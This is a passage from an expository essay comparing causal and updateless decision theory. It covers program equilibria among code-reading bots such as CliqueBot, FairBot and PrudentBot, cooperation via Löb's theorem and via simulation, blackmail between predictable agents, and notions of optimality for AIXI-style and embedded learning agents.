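The pair of universes is the closest the model comes to inspecting source code, but it isn't a full inspection. If PA proves that two agents always act alike, every universe in the model must treat them alike, even if their programs look different. Adding a comment to a program therefore never changes its outcome. The model also can't express an inspector who pays every program except X, or one who pays a dollar to programs whose source code, read as a number, is prime.

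The restriction also applies to agents. A modal theory can use only what PA proves about a universe, not the text that describes it. An ordinary program could compare the description of its universe with two stored texts, press the button if it matched the first, and do nothing if it matched the second. PA could prove what the program does in each case by following its steps, so the program would succeed in both universes. LaVictoire and Herreshoff's result therefore depends on how modal agents learn about the world, and doesn't show that every program must fail in one of the two universes.

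LaVictoire was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" for the similar reason that the agent fails to do what UDT intuitively should. An informal UDT agent would compare policies, find that the best one is to press in the first universe and not in the second, and follow it.

The model leaves out several other parts of the original dispute. It ranks outcomes but has no probabilities, so it can't represent a 99% accurate predictor or a mistaken prior. Its agents have a halting oracle, so it doesn't capture the time limits real programs face. It also has no counterpart to CDT, because a proof of "if I take this action, I get this outcome" doesn't distinguish what the action causes from what merely accompanies it. Christiano suspected that few people would appreciate the results until they were translated into a more conventional setting.

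## What if the code readers are other agents?

Players who read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting would otherwise be the best choice. No program does best against every code-reading opponent, but most of the counterexamples are opponents that act against their own interests. Opponents that make threats are an exception, because a purely selfish player can gain by threatening.

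### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player in the token trade submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before deciding whether to give its token (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The payoffs are as before. Both players get $200 if both give and $100 if both keep. If only one keeps, that player gets $300 and the other gets $0.

When nobody can read code, keeping always earns $100 more than giving. But if the other program can read code, its choice may depend on which program it faces. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. His example is a program that gives if the other program's text is identical to its own, and keeps otherwise. If both players submit it, both get $200. A player who switches to any other program faces an opponent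 that keeps, and gets at most $100.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every pure equilibrium of the original game survives when programs can read code. Two programs that always keep are therefore also in equilibrium, although always keeping is no longer a best reply to every program.

Barasz and colleagues call the copy-only program CliqueBot and credit earlier versions to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988). CliqueBot won't cooperate with a copy of itself that has one extra comment, so it is as strict about text as the inspectors who pay only CDT agents. But CliqueBot benefits from being strict, because programs with the same text will make the same choice, so it can cooperate with them safely. Its refusal to cooperate with any other program also gives other players a reason to submit the same text.

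The drawback is that two people can have the same idea and write it down differently. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note that Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee used a formula from recursion theory. The two programs would keep their tokens when they met. Adding a list of acceptable partners would help only with programs the author had thought of.

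### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which gives if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent gives to it. If PA is sound, FairBot never gives to a program that keeps.

When two FairBots meet, the outcome isn't obvious, because mutual giving and mutual keeping both seem consistent with their code. Löb's theorem settles which one happens. By this theorem, PA proves φ whenever it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". For two FairBots, possibly written in different programming languages, let A mean that the first gives to the second, and B that the second gives to the first.

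1. PA can check from the code that if PA proves A, then B is true, and that if PA proves B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both would then be true.
3. So PA proves "if PA proves A and B, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both give.

This FairBot's search for proofs has no time limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) supplies a version for real computers by proving a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

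FairBot also gives to CooperateBot, a program that always gives, although it could have kept its token and taken $300. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it gives. The first, in PA, must show that the opponent gives to PrudentBot. The second, in PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, must show that the opponent keeps its token against DefectBot, which always keeps. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but only because of the extra axiom. FairBot keeps its token against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot gives, and PA alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

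With the token payoffs, the program in each row gets the following amounts:

| Program | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs CliqueBot | vs FairBot | vs PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $300 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| CliqueBot | $300 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| FairBot | $200 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| PrudentBot | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |

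PrudentBot does at least as well as the other four against every opponent except CliqueBot. A CDT agent that can't rewrite itself plays like DefectBot, as it does against its own copy. A UDT agent sees that FairBot's choice depends on the UDT agent's policy, so it gives to FairBot if PA can prove that it gives. The CDT agents that profited from anonymity among UDT agents would lose their advantage once the UDT agents could read their code.

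Taking $300 from CooperateBot may seem mean. Barasz and colleagues compare it to deciding whether to go out with a cold. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus. There is also a strategic reason to give CooperateBots nothing, as PrudentBots do. CooperateBots earn as much as FairBots in a population of FairBots, so they could become common, and DefectBots could then exploit them.

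Giving by default can also backfire. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) compares a FairBot that has limited search time with a program that gives unless it finds a proof that its opponent will keep. Löb's theorem now works against the second program. Two copies of it each find a proof that the other will keep, so both keep. Duclaux and colleagues also analyzed what happens when the second program meets the limited FairBot. Swapping "give" and "keep" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so in a proof system that treats the two actions alike, they must make opposite choices. FairBot never gives to a program that keeps, so FairBot must be the one that keeps. It gets $300, and the second program gives and gets nothing.

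### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent's code, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solves this with a program that gives outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. If that probability is 1%, two such programs run an average of 99 nested simulations before one gives outright, and every program earlier in the chain then gives too. DefectBot averages $102 against this program, so giving is still the better reply. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also form a cooperative equilibrium.

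A program that only runs its opponents treats two opponents the same way if they behave alike, even if their source code differs. We can therefore compare the outcomes that simulation can sustain with those that text comparison can sustain to see what reading the source code adds.

Tennenholtz uses text comparison to prove that a program equilibrium exists for every outcome that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible, and in the token trade it is $100. All players submit the same text, which assigns each a strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to their minimax payoff.

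*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends simulation to games with many players. With three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more, and the process may never stop. In the paper's version, a program first draws a random "time step" for itself, then runs the others with random inputs that put them on earlier steps. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible outcome in which every player gets more than their minimax payoff. Without shared randomness, this is guaranteed only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

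A game in which three pirates split 30 gold pieces shows how simulation can fail. They get 10 each if all cooperate. If pirate 1 defects, she gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Programs that compare texts can sustain the equal split, because any change in her text makes both of the others hire lawyers. Now suppose the programs use simulation without shared randomness, and pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time. The others' simulations are independent, so sometimes only one of them notices and hires a lawyer. She averages at least 10.75 pieces against lawyers, and about 10.66 if the others punish her by defecting instead. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain the equal split in this setting, provided that they can't punish a defector by refusing to halt. Reading text therefore makes some extra outcomes possible,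 though in many games it adds little.

### No program is best against everyone

The proof that no program is best against every code reader carries over to games between programs. For any program X, let Y be a program that keeps against X and gives to every other program. X gets at most $100 against Y, while DefectBot gets $300. (If X is DefectBot, use DefectBot with an extra comment.)

Barasz and colleagues hoped for a better result among modal agents, which respond only to what can be proved about their opponents' behaviour, but they found three obstacles.

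TrollBot gives to an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent gives to DefectBot. PrudentBot gets $100 from TrollBot and $100 from DefectBot. A program that gives to DefectBot and keeps against everyone else gets $300 from TrollBot and nothing from DefectBot, so it does better on average than PrudentBot if more than a third of their opponents are TrollBot and the rest are DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently, some third modal agent gives to one and keeps against the other.

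JustBot gives to any program that provably gives to FairBot. A program that gives only to programs whose text exactly matches FairBot's can therefore take $300 from JustBot. Modal agents can't do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and no modal agent can tell them apart.

The last obstacle is a family of slow FairBots, which base their decisions on increasingly strong consistency axioms. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slower members of this family. Barasz and colleagues state this result but omit the proof because it had become too long.

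### Would a selfish player single out a theory?

Because of its grudge against X, Y gives its token to DefectBot and gets nothing, when keeping it would have earned $100. TrollBot makes the same mistake with opponents that keep theirs. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot "arising naturally", but they have no formal version of this argument.

The intuition behind it is sound. A player's payoff in the token trade depends on what the other program does, not on how it decides, so a selfish player has reason to care about code only as a guide to behaviour. CliqueBot uses code this way, since an exact match is a crude but reliable sign that the other program will give. In a related result, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if every player can change what their program does without changing what the other player sees, pure program equilibria produce only the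 outcomes of pure equilibria in the original game. In the token trade, that means both players keep. The condition could hold if players saw only how each other's programs behaved in tests, and the programs could behave differently in the real game.

Even a selfish player may treat two programs with the same behaviour differently if it can't read both equally well. FairBot, like the universes that pay for provable button presses, gives nothing to a program whose cooperation PA can't prove. A player in a hurry might also refuse to deal with any program labelled "CDT", including a CDT agent that has committed itself to giving.

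Sometimes it makes sense to submit a program that yields only to one exact text. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes two players who each want a different slot. One might submit a program that yields if the other's code is "always my slot" and otherwise chooses the player's own preferred slot. This makes sense if a clash is worse than yielding, because the "always my slot" program never yields. But if each player thinks the other has probably submitted the yielding program, both will submit "always my slot" and clash.

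### Threats against agents known to give in

A blackmailer exploits the predictability that FairBot rewards. Suppose he can demand $10,000 and, if refused, do $100,000 of damage, which would cost him $1,000. The threat is profitable if the probability that the victim pays is more than 1/11. If a CDT agent believes the threat, it will pay, since $10,000 is less than $100,000. A blackmailer who has read the agent's code knows this, so he makes the threat.

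If the blackmailer threatens only agents that he expects to pay, a UDT agent can prevent the threat with a policy of refusing. If he misreads a refuser with probability e, refusing costs $100,000e on average and paying costs $10,000, so refusing is better when e is below 10%. *On Functional Decision Theory* reports that FDT also recommends refusing in a similar case. A defender of CDT can answer that once the threat has arrived, refusing costs an extra $90,000. As in counterfactual mugging, the disagreement is about whether to judge the policy or the act.

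The blackmailer cares whether an agent will pay, not which decision theory it follows. A CDT agent would be safe if, before he read its code, it had rewritten itself to refuse, and a UDT agent would pay if it expected most blackmailers to threaten everyone. The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer similarly profits from any buyer whose choice she can predict, whatever theory the buyer follows.

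Threats can also affect how players divide the gains from cooperation. In the token trade, Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which one player always gives and the other gives only 51% of the time. The first player averages $102 and the second $249. Suppose the second player submits a program that offers these terms and keeps its token if the other player rejects them. An opponent that always chooses the best reply accepts, because rejecting would leave it with $100. An opponent known to reject anything less than an equal split would have received an equal offer, worth $200.

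But some players may make the unequal offer to everyone without predicting anything, and rejecting their offer costs the opponent $2. They submit the same program as a player who made the unequal offer after predicting the opponent's policy, so the opponent can't tell from the code whether its policy influenced the offer. No policy does best against both kinds of player, although both are pursuing their own interests. A UDT agent rejects the offer if it thinks more than 2% of these players would have predicted its policy and offered an equal split, so its choice again depends on its prior.

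## Is either theory optimal in a weaker sense?

No program does as well as every rival in every code-reading environment, but there are weaker standards of optimality. Every agent is Pareto optimal and none is strongly asymptotically optimal, so neither standard can rank the two theories. UDT usually ranks first on average performance, but that ranking depends on how we weight the environments.

### Pareto optimality

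An agent is Pareto optimal on a class of environments if no rival does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This standard can sometimes separate CDT from UDT. If the class contains only Newcomb's problem and environments that don't read the agent's source code, CDT is not Pareto optimal, because UDT earns more in Newcomb's problem and does as well in the other environments.

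But if we add the offer of $1000 to CDT agents, UDT no longer does as well as CDT in every environment, so this one addition makes CDT Pareto optimal again. Across all environments that can read source code, every program is Pareto optimal, because for each program there is an environment that pays only agents with that exact source code.

The standard fares no better if nothing reads code. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study agents that don't know which environment they are in and must learn from experience. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, although these environments respond only to actions:

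1. Take any policy π and any rival that does better than π somewhere. At some point, the two must act differently after the same history.
2. Build an environment that reproduces this history and then waits for the next action. If the agent does what π would do, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it does anything else, it gets 0 forever.
3. The policy π does better than the rival here, so the rival doesn't do at least as well everywhere.

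Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Even an agent that never does anything has them, and so does one that walks off every cliff. Restricting the class to simple environments doesn't help much, because a buddy environment only has to store one finite history and one action.

This doesn't contradict the proof that CDT and UDT are optimal in non-reading environments. Unlike that proof, Pareto optimality doesn't weight environments by probability, so one absurd environment in which an agent does well counts as much as a million ordinary ones in which it does badly.

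### Learning to be optimal

An agent that starts ignorant will make mistakes, so we could require only that it eventually stops making them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy from the present onwards approaches the best value still available. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between these two values, averaged over time, approaches zero, which allows it to keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

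No agent meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, at least if it discounts future rewards in a computable way. Suppose an agent can go up, which always pays 1/2, or down, which always pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down moves, because each run would lower its value by too much. Now change the environment so that, after that point, a long enough run of down moves makes every further down move pay 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers the change and continues to get at most 1/2 when it could get at least 3/4.

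No deterministic program meets the weak standard either. For any such program, Lattimore and Hutter build an environment that calculates what the program would do, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The program always gets 0, while an agent that always acts differently gets 1 every time. Like Skalse's box-filler, this environment contains a hard-coded copy of one agent. Some uncomputable agents meet the weak standard if they discount the future geometrically, meaning by a constant factor at each step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent meets the standard under another discount rule, which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older.

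It isn't clear that we should want an agent to meet this standard anyway. An agent that stumbles into a disaster it can't escape counts as optimal from then on, since no other action would do better. Leike and Hutter add that a weakly optimal agent has to explore so much that it will take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Under both CDT and UDT, an agent would explore only when its own beliefs make that worthwhile, so failing this test hardly counts against either theory.

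### Weighing the environments

We can rank the two theories by giving each environment a weight and comparing average payoffs. Suppose neither agent can rewrite itself, and the weights are a for the offer to CDT agents, b for the offer to UDT agents, and c for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The remaining weight goes to environments that don't read the agent's source code, where the theories tie.

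| Environment | Weight | CDT agent gets | UDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to CDT agents | a | $1,000 | $0 |
| Offer to UDT agents | b | $0 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | c | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

UDT has the higher average when

$1,000b + $1,000,000c > $1,000a + $1,000c,

which simplifies to 999c > a − b. If a is 1% and b is zero, c has to exceed only about one in 100,000. But the figure of 999 comes from the size of the prizes. If each inspector paid $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, the condition would be 0.999c > a − b, and Newcomb's problem would have to be slightly more likely than the difference between the two offers.

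A prior that treats the two labels alike sets a equal to b. The payments for labels then cancel, however large they are, and UDT leads if c is above zero. We can extend this to every pair of programs X and Y that have the same policy. For each environment, there is another that swaps how X and Y are treated. If the prior gives both environments the same weight, X and Y have the same average payoff. Each policy then has a single expected utility again, which restores the step in UDT's optimality proof that fails when an environment can read code. Code reading no longer matters on average, so the ranking depends on the cases where the environment reads behaviour.

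If these cases include dankane's reversed offer, UDT may only match CDT, but a UDT agent that uses these weights as its prior never does worse than CDT.

Assuming that the labels are alike is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the inspectors, but less so in a world where people have heard of CDT and UDT. According to *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, CDT is the academic standard, and researchers in economics, statistics and philosophy take for granted that rational people use it. An inspector who wanted to reward rationality would therefore be more likely to pay CDT agents, so a is probably larger than b. If the difference is one in a thousand and the prizes are as in the table, UDT still leads as long as c exceeds about one in a million.

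### Can we choose a neutral prior?

The best-known attempt at a neutral weighting is the universal prior, which gives every computable environment some weight but makes complex environments exponentially less likely. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, starts with this prior. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all these environments, and Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to define a numerical score for intelligence.

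But how simple an environment looks depends on the programming language used to describe it. Leike and Hutter show that a strange enough language can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI's first action under the usual prior is to go left, and that in some environment going left leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A new prior that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, and divides the rest as before, still counts as universal. Under the new prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that doesn't start by going left scores at least 0.999.

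An odd prior can also make the agent itself behave badly. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never get reward again if it departs from some chosen policy. AIXI then sticks to that policy as long as it brings in a reasonable reward, and never learns that this belief is false. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets only a third of them right, AIXI will do worse than an agent that guesses at random.

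These priors are contrived, and we could try to ban them by requiring a natural programming language. Leike and Hutter mention that Müller (2010) tried to find one by looking at how easily languages can simulate each other, but the calculation has no solution. If we instead require that the language be easy to translate into a standard one, we still have to choose the standard.

I don't think this makes every ranking arbitrary. A prior that puts 99.9% of its weight on a punishment for going left is a bad guide to any world we have reason to expect, and so is a prior on which most inspectors reward labels. But we object to such priors because of what we know about the world, not because of the mathematics, so the comparison of CDT with UDT depends partly on which environments agents actually meet.

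### How common is mind reading?

Soares claims that Newcomblike problems are "the norm", though the 2014 post leaves the argument for later. Parfit's hitchhiker and Alice's card game support the claim, since their predictors need only ordinary judgement.

Sceptics reply that real mind readers are rare, and that a decision theory should be built for problems agents are likely to face. The chess computer Deep Blue beat human players by maximising its expected success, without any theory about Omega.

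However, the rarity of predictors doesn't by itself favour CDT. The theories tie in environments that don't read the agent's source code, so adding a million chess games to the comparison shrinks the average difference but doesn't change which theory is ahead. That depends on how often predictors appear compared with problems that CDT wins.

One such problem is a false alarm, in which an agent wrongly thinks it faces a predictor. Suppose the transparent box holds t dollars, the opaque box holds B dollars if it is full, and a fraction r of apparent predictors are real and perfect. The rest fill the opaque box or leave it empty regardless of the agent's policy. An agent that always takes one box gets B − t more than a two-boxer when the predictor is real, and t less when it isn't. Taking one box is therefore better on average if r is more than t/B. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000,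 more than one in a thousand apparent predictors must be real. If the opaque box holds only $2,000 when full, more than half must be.

So the sceptics have a point about everyday cases, where an agent often gains little more from being predictable than it gives up. A UDT agent with an accurate estimate of r would take both boxes when r is too low. An agent that one-boxes whenever someone claims to be a predictor would lose money to every fraud.

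Frequent reading is more plausible among computer programs. AI systems might show each other their source code, and each could then predict the other about as well as Omega could. Since selfish players care about code mainly as a guide to behaviour, code sharing should produce many more behaviour-reading problems than payments for labels. In the weighted comparison, code sharing raises c more than it raises a or b.

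But easily copied programs also make hard-coded theories more common. Suppose an agent meets, with weight h, the bot that runs UDT whoever is playing. Against this bot, a CDT agent gets $300 and a UDT agent gets $200. If a equals b, UDT then leads when $999,000c exceeds $100h, or when the bot is less than 9,990 times as likely as Newcomb's problem. UDT has this wide a margin only because Newcomb's predictor gives away so much money. If the behaviour-reading case is instead a token trade against a bot built from the agent's own program, the choice is the same one the robot's programmer faced, and UDT leads only if opponents copy the agent more often than they already contain UDT. This condition becomes harder to meet as UDT becomes more popular.

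### Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI's optimality doesn't cover any of these cases, because AIXI is defined as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player who affects the game only by pressing buttons. Recent work has tried to model the agent as part of its environment and recover some kind of optimality.

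Wyeth and Hutter start with the most direct change, a "joint AIXI" that uses a single universal prior to predict both its observations and its own actions, as if one set of laws produced both. They show that this predictor can fail in an almost trivial environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the reward matching the action does not converge to 1. A standard adjustment, which makes the predictor's probabilities add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

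The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions designed to confuse the predictor. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, and it is an open question whether it learns to behave well when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave UDT aside because they consider it too large a departure from AIXI.

A more successful approach deals with agents that predict one another. Ordinary AIXI has trouble with this because it considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world containing a second AIXI isn't among them. Adding that world may change the agent's best policy, which then requires adding another world. Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, meaning that each player assigns positive probability to what the others will actually do.

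Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, meet the condition with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some borderline questions at random. With its help, they prove two results:

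- If the players know the rules of an endlessly repeated game and each maximises expected utility, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy while the others keep theirs.
- If the players don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, they can use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The probability that a player's strategy is nearly a best response to its actual situation approaches 1.

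Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't rule out the second result, because their agents don't randomise. A computer can also approximate the strategies better and better, although it can't compute how close the approximation is. But a best response only has to be best from the player's present position, so a player that has already ruined its prospects can still be playing one.

These theorems are about optimality in CDT's sense, because each player treats the others' strategies as fixed. Two players who care about little beyond the current round of a token trade will therefore keep their tokens, even if they run the same program.

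*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, which include both the agent and its environment. Such an agent treats each possible action as evidence about which universe it is in. If another player probably runs similar code, giving a token is evidence that the other player will give too. This is how EDT chooses, and it can lead two copies to cooperate.

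A preference for simple universes encourages this reasoning. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length, so Meulemans and colleagues can prove that under a universal prior, an agent's own policy is always somewhat informative about its environment. They also point out that AI systems built from the same base model really are similar.

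In their main theorem, Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The theorem assumes a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and that the agent never assigns zero probability to any of its possible actions. They construct priors that provide the grain of truth, using either a reflective oracle or a new idealised predictor.

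This is optimality judged by the agent's own beliefs. Experience corrects an agent's predictions about the actions it takes, but an agent that never gives its token may never learn what would have happened if it had. The agents reach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

The theorem also doesn't show that an embedded agent does as well as any program that could replace it. A CDT agent that secretly replaced one of two cooperating agents would do better than the agent it replaced, as it does against the UDT bot. The result is also weaker than UDT's, because the agents choose each action given what they have already observed. Like other EDT agents, they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if both were transparent. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting, and say that evidential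 reasoning is closer to how current AI models make predictions.

An inspector who pays agents $1000 for having particular source code creates no difficulty for any of these learning agents, but they can't compete for the money. An agent with the wrong code can learn to predict correctly that it will never be paid.
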